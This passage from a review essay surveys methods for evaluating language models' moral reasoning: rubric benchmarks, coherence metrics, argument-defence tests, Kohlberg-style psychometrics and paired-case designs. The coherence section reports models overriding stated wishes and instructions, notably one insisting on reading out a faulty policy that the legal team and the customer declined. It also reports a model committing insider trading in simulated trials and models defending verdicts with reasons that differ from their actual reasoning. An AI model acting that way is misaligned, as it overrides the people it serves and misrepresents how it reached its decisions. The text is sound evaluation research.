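The models also included points that the philosophers had missed. In one case, a music journalist is deciding whether to write about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The human rubric included the points that the rest of the band may be blameless and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric left these out, but included the point that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias the decision. On 100 cases that Zhu and Lazar chose because the human rubrics seemed to contain many distinctive points, the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many unique criteria as the human ones. But about 45% of the models' unique criteria were about practical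 wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The human and model rubrics had about the same number of unique criteria on consequences, harms and benefits.

Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the human rubrics. In one case, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The judge decided that GPT-5.4's answer considered whether the dog would have enough space and exercise there. But it failed the answer on a criterion from a human rubric, which required it to "honestly" assess whether a small room was suitable and humane. The extra wording seems to be why GPT-5.4 lost credit for a point it had made.

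Under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public cases and rewrote those that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

This is less persuasive than the comparison of rubrics, because many of the rewritten criteria were also much easier. One original criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. That is probably too narrow, since someone could give excellent advice without mentioning precedent. The new version only requires the answer to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating, so it no longer tests whether the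 model thought of precedent. Among three of the stronger models, scores on the rewritten criteria rose from about 59% to 96%, which made them easier than the criteria that needed no change, where scores were about 87%.

Asking GPT-5.4 what most good answers would include is also somewhat circular, since its standard for a good answer may resemble what models usually write. Zhu and Lazar had three models from different companies check the criteria for 100 cases, and each found more violations in the human rubrics than in the models' rubrics taken together. But all three agreed on a violation for only 24% of the human criteria. Independent philosophers would be better judges of whether a good answer could leave out a particular point.

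Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, we can't tell whether a score of 60% is good. The experts' answers from the original study might provide one, but their scores are ambiguous. Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the experts' best answers earned 53% to 55% of the weight, less than the average for any of the 13 models. But the formula in their paper gives a scale from −1 to 1, on which scores of 0.53 and 0.55 would both mean about 77% of the weight, more than any of the models earned.

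A researcher can test directly whether a model used a consideration it didn't mention. In the prom case, the researcher could have the first friend say they would now rather go with someone else. If the model's advice changed, it was probably already taking the friend's wishes into account.

### Coherence without an agreed verdict

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, look for errors in the pattern of a model's verdicts. They argue that a model can't reliably follow any moral standard unless its verdicts are coherent, and they propose four conditions:

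- **Stability:** rewording a case without changing any relevant fact does not change how often the model takes a given action.
- **Monotonicity:** as one relevant factor increases, such as the amount of harm, the model becomes steadily more likely or steadily less likely to act, without reversing.
- **Decisiveness:** the model nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- **Pareto viability:** the model does not choose an option when everyone involved prefers another one that the relevant authorities permit.

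The researchers score each condition, with 1 as the best result. Suppose that the harm in a case rises over five levels, and a model acts in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 60% of trials. Its rate has moved by 80 percentage points in total but ends only 40 points above where it began, so its monotonicity is 40/80, or 0.5, before a correction for sampling noise. If p is the rate at one level, decisiveness is

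1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p)),

which here gives 0.17. A model that always acted or never acted would score 1, and one that acted half the time would score 0. For Pareto viability, the score is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices, so guessing between the two options scores 0. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of all four scores, so a failure on one condition can't be offset by success on the others.

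Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In the first, a model monitors an industrial plant and detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The possible harm ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. In the second job, a model can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can answer a question about a financial company's data policy or just provide a link. Some versions of each case remove the conflict, for example by having the manager approve the intervention. Each model went through 10,500 trials.

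No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and success in one job did not reliably predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policy. Monotonicity was usually high. Indecision was a more common problem, especially on the data policy, and rewording alone changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points.

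Models that behave in opposite ways can score almost equally well on the coherence standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the data policy and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to hold back in 85% to 90% of trials and scored 0.80. Claude's main failure was insisting on giving the details itself when the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

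Some incoherence may not be a moral error, though, because choosing at random between two equally defensible options may be reasonable. Decisiveness also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In a separate test about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5% of trials at the lowest temperature and 53% at a moderate one. By the formula above, its decisiveness would fall from about 0.8 to almost zero, although the model and the case were the same.

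The main weakness is that a coherent policy can be bad. Monotonicity allows movement in either direction, so a model would pass if it became steadily more likely to try to sell the elderly customer an upgrade as the price rose. Libert and colleagues present coherence as a minimum requirement, not a complete standard of good behaviour.

### Defending a verdict against criticism

A model that gives a bad verdict consistently might still be unable to defend it. The same team tested this in Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert's *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), using 200 highly ambiguous dilemmas and the same nine models. The procedure had four steps:

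1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers record both its reasoning before the verdict and the justification it then presents.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the type of argument and writes the critical questions that this type of argument invites.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

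Suppose a model says that a nurse should report a colleague who drinks at work, because patients could be harmed. This is an argument from consequences, so a critic could ask how likely the harm is and whether reporting would also have bad effects. If the model appealed instead to a rule against drinking at work, the critic could ask whether the rule allows exceptions. The standard therefore doesn't favour one moral theory.

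About 18% of the judgements recorded at least one failure. Most failures came from insufficient grounds, and claims were rarely irrelevant or unacceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. The table compares the models' failure rates with their coherence scores.

| Model | Average coherence | Failed defences, % |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 11.3 |
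| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.73 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 12.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.66 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 was the least coherent model but had the fewest failed defences. If anything, the more coherent models tended to have more failed defences, though nine models and three jobs are too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.4 was also one of the two judges. The researchers could test only its final justifications because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. Some of Llama's failures occurred because it didn't follow the required format.

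Claude's high failure rate is hard to interpret. Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", about 13 per 1,000 words compared with 9 in the others, and models usually qualified their claims rather than contradicting them. Henselmans and colleagues chose these dilemmas because they are ambiguous, so admitting that an argument doesn't settle the matter may be the most accurate response. It could also be a way to avoid taking a position, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between the two. A model that confidently defended a weak argument might therefore score better than one that pointed out the argument's limits.

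They conclude that the results count against a strong version of the facsimile view, on which a model that only imitates moral reasoning would be unable to defend its verdicts under questioning. But a model can learn from text how to answer standard objections. It could then defend a verdict with reasons that played no part in producing it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it had not used. For each model whose reasoning was available, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may arise because the judge classified similar arguments differently.

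### Errors that need no moral theory

An evaluator can identify several kinds of error without deciding which moral theory is correct. The table lists what the evaluator must assume to identify each kind.

| Error | Example | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating the case | Advising the student as if no one else had been promised the prom | The facts of the case |
| Self-contradiction | Saying that promises must never be broken, then recommending that the student break one | Basic logic |
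| Misapplying a named theory | Leaving one person's suffering out of a utilitarian calculation | What the theory requires, but not that it is true |
| Treating equivalent cases differently | Changing the advice because of a synonym | Which differences are irrelevant |
| Choosing what everyone involved rejects | Insisting on reading out a faulty policy that the customer would rather read online | That unanimous and authorised wishes should decide the matter |

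The first two need no moral assumptions. They also seem to be uncommon in the defences that Henselmans and colleagues studied, where only about 2% of the judgements were that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its argument. The last two need modest moral assumptions. Swapping a word for a synonym clearly makes no moral difference, but people may disagree about whether it matters that someone in need is a relative or a stranger. Someone who believes in an absolute duty of openness might reject the final assumption.

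Misapplying a moral theory comes closest to an ordinary mistake. Chiu and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for 150 cases in which models had to reason according to one of five theories. Models averaged about 65% on utilitarianism and 66% on Kant's ethics, but 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% on a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreements. These scores depend on how the experts interpreted each theory. Kierans and colleagues point out that researchers have no shared, detailed account of what each theory requires, so different benchmarks may test different versions of the same theory.

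It is harder to show that a model has given a consideration the wrong weight. Two models could both mention that an upgrade would suit the elderly customer and that she is worried about money, yet give opposite advice. To say that one of them is mistaken, an evaluator needs a view about how much each point matters. The evaluator usually needs such a view to call an omission a mistake too, unless the model's own argument depends on the missing point.

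Evaluators can still write an answer key for some moral questions. Nearly every moral theory condemns driving home after four beers, so a model that recommends it has made a moral error whichever of those theories is right. But a correct answer to such an easy question is weak evidence that the model reasoned its way there.

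## Which patterns of moral judgement separate reasoning from moral language?

A model can learn from text that people admire appeals to dignity, fairness and rights, and then make those appeals regardless of the case. People can do this too, and a single answer may only sound wise, so psychologists who study moral development have designed tests that score the pattern of a person's answers.

### Which considerations a person ranks highest

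Many of these tests draw on Lawrence Kohlberg, who divided moral reasoning into six stages. In stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and their own interests. In stages 3 and 4, they think about approval, rules and social order. In stages 5 and 6, which he called post-conventional, they appeal to principles, such as justice and human rights, that can override a society's rules. Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas, including whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Scorers then assigned people's explanations to a stage.

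James Rest replaced the interview with a multiple-choice test, the Defining Issues Test, in the 1970s. After reading a dilemma, a person rates the importance of 12 short considerations and ranks the top four. A post-conventional consideration earns 4 points if ranked first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Multiplying the total by 10 gives the P-score for that dilemma. If a person's first and third choices are the only post-conventional ones, the P-score is 10 × (4 + 2), or 60.

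To detect people who choose statements because they sound impressive, Rest included five lofty but meaningless statements among the 72 in the full test. An invented example is "whether duty precedes the horizon of its own necessity". These statements earn points by rank in the same way. According to *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), 8 or more of these points invalidated all of a person's answers. A revised version allows up to 10. This check does not detect random answering, because someone who ranked the statements at random would average only about 4 points. Rest used a separate check for that, comparing each person's ratings with their rankings.

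In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave seven models five of Rest's dilemmas and four new ones. GPT-4 had an average P-score of 55.7, within the usual range for graduate students. GPT-3 scored 29.8, slightly below the 30.6 expected from random ranking. Pupils in the last years of school also average about 30, but because they tend to prefer considerations from the earlier stages, whereas GPT-3 often picked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of content.

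GPT-4's average also obscures a low score on one dilemma, which asks whether to report an escaped prisoner who has led an exemplary life. Its average without that dilemma was 58.8, which implies a score of about 31 on it, where random ranking would give 25. The team presented each dilemma 48 times, with the statements and answer options in different orders, and every model's scores varied considerably. They had set the models to choose words with as little randomness as possible, so much of this variation probably came from the order, which has no moral significance.

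*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models' scores also fall when the language or the prompt changes, which suggests that they match the form of good answers without reasoning from principles. This is a fair reading of the prompt effect, but the language effect is more ambiguous. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) used translated prompts and ran the replies through Google Translate. A model could do badly on that test just because it reads the language poorly.

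The P-score also doesn't show whether a model ranked meaningless statements as important. A model that ranked two post-conventional statements first and second, and two meaningless ones third and fourth, would still score 70. The rankings of the meaningless statements may be the most useful part of the test for separating reasoning from moral language.

### Rating arguments against one's own opinion

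Georg Lind objected that the Defining Issues Test scores people by an outside standard and gives them no moral task to perform. His alternative, the Moral Competence Test, measures whether people can recognise a good argument for the side they reject. A person reads two dilemmas, says whether each main character acted rightly, and then rates arguments for and against each decision from −4 to +4 (Lind, 2021, *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*). Each side has one argument for each of Kohlberg's six stages.

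The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that comes from the quality of the arguments. The table shows a simplified calculation with one strong and one weak argument on each side.

| How the person rates arguments | Strong, agrees with them | Weak, agrees with them | Strong, disagrees | Weak, disagrees | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By quality | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 | 100 |
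| By agreement | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| By both | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 20 |

In the last row, the squared ratings add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9, or 20. Strong arguments average +1 and weak ones −1, so quality accounts for 4 × 1², or 4, of the 20, and agreement accounts for the other 16.

Average C-scores in groups of people rarely exceed 30, because most people rate arguments largely by whether they agree with them. Lind also reports that people told to fake a more advanced moral outlook can do so, but can't fake a higher C-score. This would be useful in a test for language models, which can easily produce advanced moral vocabulary.

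Published results for language models on this test are hard to find, and a high score would need careful interpretation. The test is difficult for people because they have to be fair to arguments against their own opinion. A model with no settled opinion would not face this difficulty, and might outscore most people without the ability the test is meant to measure. The score also depends on how much the quality of the arguments affects the ratings, not on the direction of the effect, so someone who always preferred the worst arguments would get 100 in the simplified calculation. Lind says the test has hardly changed in over 40 years, so it may well be in the models' training data.

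The validity of Lind's test for people is also open to question. In three studies, Faiciuc (2023) found that a rival questionnaire may better reflect impartial concern for others.

### Late-stage language on every dilemma

Models answering freely use the language of Kohlberg's highest stages in most of their responses. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. They prompted the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned more than 600 responses to stages. It put 86% in stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for typical human adults. Stage 4, the most common among people, accounted for only 10% of the models' responses.

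Model size and prompt type made little difference. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, had an average stage of 5.17. The averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 (stolen food) to 5.61 (the trolley problem). Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally lies behind it.

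The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Rest and colleagues had already warned against scoring explanations. They noted that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of the feminist psychologist Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. They suspected that people asked to explain a judgement often repeat what they think current theorists say. A model trained on those theorists' work could do this even more easily, which supports the charge of ventriloquism. But Rest and colleagues also thought interviewers find little post-conventional thinking because many people can't put what they know into words. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore be a difference in fluency.

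There is also no obvious reason why a model should pass through a child's stages. It learns from adults' writing, and a person who had studied ethics might appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too. Kasat and colleagues are right that a system which gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them, but these outputs only fell into the same broad stages. Two answers can both appeal to human rights and still depend on quite different facts.

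According to Tanmay and colleagues, critics object that Kohlberg's scheme favours individualistic cultures, has a gender bias and neglects intuition and emotion. Rest and colleagues defend it mainly as an account of how people think about laws and institutions, and consider it less suited to personal relationships. A model could get a high stage score for a poor answer if it discussed universal rights when asked about a friend's feelings.

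A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would be better evidence of empty language. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave a justification from stage 5 or 6 for a choice the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained to reason at length.

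However, a choice probably doesn't belong to any one stage. Lind could write arguments from all six stages both for and against each decision, so some of these mismatches may come from how the researchers classified the choices. A model would contradict itself more clearly if it wrote that saving a life always matters more than property, then wrote that Heinz should not steal the drug.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

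Written dilemmas make the moral problem easier to identify because they leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a question that makes the conflict obvious. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models perform without this help.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of people answered questions about 12 published cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying relevant features.

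The second experiment used 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The estimates imply that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one in about 53% of comparisons in the first experiment, but only 41% in the second. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The models' main difficulty seems to have been identifying the relevant features. This fits the finding that models could list most of the philosophers' considerations on MoReBench, since its cases came already prepared.

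The human answers set a fairly high standard because the researchers had selected the best one for each case. But in the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the other people. Either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases, or the raters couldn't recognise the difference. The answers also varied in style, which may have swayed the raters.

A more serious problem is that the two experiments used different cases, so the irrelevant detail may not explain the whole change. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also rewrote the new cases, and it was not among the three that fell behind. A stronger experiment would give models and people the same case with and without the extra detail. All six models are now old, so the results can't show how well current ones pick out relevant facts.

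### Labels, wording and mood

Changes that are unimportant under any moral theory can also alter a model's verdict. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decided whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes failed. In one scenario, the car could kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

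Takemoto labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg relabelled them "(A)" and "(B)", the models' choices changed, often reversing. Oh and Demberg also found that some characteristics of the potential victims appeared more often under one label than the other. A model that favoured "Case 1" could therefore seem to favour a certain kind of person. With balanced scenarios, some of the apparent moral preferences disappeared.

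The models were much more reliable when the scenario posed no dilemma. In the hard cases, they may have been nearly indifferent between the options, so that even a label could change their choice. Indifference would make the changes less alarming, but it would also mean that the original choices were weak evidence of the models' values. People's survey answers also depend on presentation, but Oh and Demberg cite research in which models changed their answers after typos and random letter changes, which people are known to withstand.

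The mood of nearby text can also affect how models answer moral questions. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 short texts and images, a third of them pleasant (such as a text describing a picnic), a third neutral and a third unpleasant (such as a text describing a foul smell). They put these before moral questions and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed.

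On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. But compared with adding neutral texts, the drop was no more than 9 points for any model. At least two-thirds of Llama's drop therefore came from adding text of any kind.

Mood mattered more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's behaviour in everyday situations. The model was 48 points more likely to call an action wrong when given unpleasant texts than when given no text, and 53 points more likely than when given neutral texts. On longer posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, the texts still changed the models' verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

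Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and neither did letting Qwen3 4B reason first. In one case, Qwen3 reasoned that a bad experience with a messy roommate might influence what the user decided. It may have been predicting what a person in that mood would do rather than judging what the person should do, much as Centaur predicted choices from people's earlier behaviour. Mood is relevant to a prediction, so errors like this may come from misreading the question. Three of the four models tested with texts were very small, and GPT-4.1, the only large one, showed smaller effects.

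Shaw and colleagues compare these results with experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Those experiments measured helping, not moral judgement, and critics dispute their validity. No group of people answered the same questions after the same texts, so we can't say whether the models were more distractible than people.

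### A test with paired cases

None of these experiments alone shows whether a model responds to moral considerations in particular or to any change at all. To find out, a researcher could write two variants of each case, one with a change that should alter the verdict and one with a change that shouldn't. The cases and results below are invented to show how the test would work.

| Original case | Relevant change | Irrelevant change | Consideration |
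|---|---|---|---|
| Mara wants to read her flatmate's diary | The flatmate has asked her to read it | The diary is green instead of red | Consent |
| Tom promised a friend a lift but would rather stay in bed | The friend no longer needs the lift | The question is whether Tom may stay in bed, not whether he must go | Promises |
| A cook wants to put peanuts in a stew | One of the guests is allergic to peanuts | The cook's bus smelled foul that morning | Harm |
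| A teacher wants to give her nephew extra time in an exam | The school gives extra time to every pupil with his disability | The answer options appear in reverse order | Fairness |

Consistency depends on the action the model recommends. A model that answers yes to "Must Tom go?" should answer no to "May Tom stay?", because both answers mean that he must go.

Suppose the full test has 40 cases, ten for each consideration, and two models give these results.

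| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes after a relevant change | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Verdict changes after an irrelevant change | 30 of 40 (75%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

A test with only the relevant changes would give both models the same score, 80%. When the test also includes irrelevant changes, model A changes its verdict almost as readily for a new colour as for a new moral fact. Only 32 of its 62 changed verdicts (52%) followed a relevant change, compared with 32 of 36 (89%) for model B. Model A's 80% is therefore hardly any evidence that it responds to moral considerations, while model B's is strong evidence that it distinguishes most of the relevant changes from the irrelevant ones.

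Model A might still have some moral understanding that another weakness hides. For example, a model that always chose the first option would change its verdict whenever the options were reversed. Asking for open-ended answers would remove that problem. The researcher should also check the direction of each change, because a model is wrong both times if it permits Mara to read the diary when the flatmate hasn't asked her to and forbids it when the flatmate has.

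Model B may be responding to moral vocabulary rather than to the situation. To test this, the researcher could add a third version in which the flatmate has asked Mara to read a recipe. The wording is nearly the same as in the relevant change, but it gives Mara no permission to read the diary. If model B still approves of her reading the diary, it is probably reacting to the phrase "has asked her to read". The researcher could also surround the relevant fact with a page of ordinary detail, to see whether model B's judgement still reflects it.

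### Finding the missing consideration

Model B failed to change its verdict after eight relevant changes. A Q-matrix, which lists the moral considerations behind each change, could show whether those failures involve the same consideration. In the simplest version, each change involves only one. Suppose model B responded correctly to all ten changes about consent, all ten about harm and nine of the ten about promises, but only three of the ten about fairness. If the eight failures were distributed at random among the 40 changes, the chance that at least seven would involve the same consideration would be about 1 in 5,300.

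This would suggest a specific weakness, but not its cause. Model B might not recognise unfairness, or might recognise it but give it too little weight. Asking it to list the relevant considerations would help distinguish these explanations. The fairness cases might also just be longer or more confusing, so the researcher would need to write new ones before drawing a conclusion.

Cases that involve two considerations are harder to score. Suppose Tom can keep his promise only by leaving a sick child alone. People who understand both promises and harm can still disagree about what he should do if the illness is mild, so an answer that DINA would treat as a missing skill or a slip may only reflect a different weighting of the two. It would be safer to estimate the model's skill with each consideration from simple cases first, then use the mixed cases to study how it weighs them.

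### What could mislead the paired test

Reasonable people may disagree about whether a change is relevant. Some believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one, while others think that only the outcome matters. A model that follows the first view will seem erratic if the researcher calls that difference irrelevant, and a model that follows the second will seem insensitive if the researcher calls it relevant. People with different moral views should therefore classify the changes before any model is tested, and the researcher should score the disputed ones separately. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities and found that 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent, but only ten checked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range.

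Random variation can make a model look sensitive to changes that had no effect. A model that gives its usual verdict on 95% of runs will give different verdicts on two runs of the same case about 10% of the time. That could explain model B's four changed verdicts but hardly model A's 30, because two independent answers to the same yes-or-no question differ at most half the time on average. Even at that maximum rate, the chance of 30 or more changed verdicts in 40 cases is about 1 in 900. Repeating each unchanged case would show how much each model's verdicts vary at random.

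Memorised cases could make a model look better or worse at moral reasoning than it is. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 evaluations used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have seen in training. A model that has read many discussions of the trolley problem may know the accepted verdict on each standard variant, and so appear to respond to the relevant differences between them. But if a researcher changes the Heinz dilemma so that the inventor offers Heinz the drug for free, a model might still defend the theft from memory, as models did with altered riddles, even if it could judge an unfamiliar case about theft.
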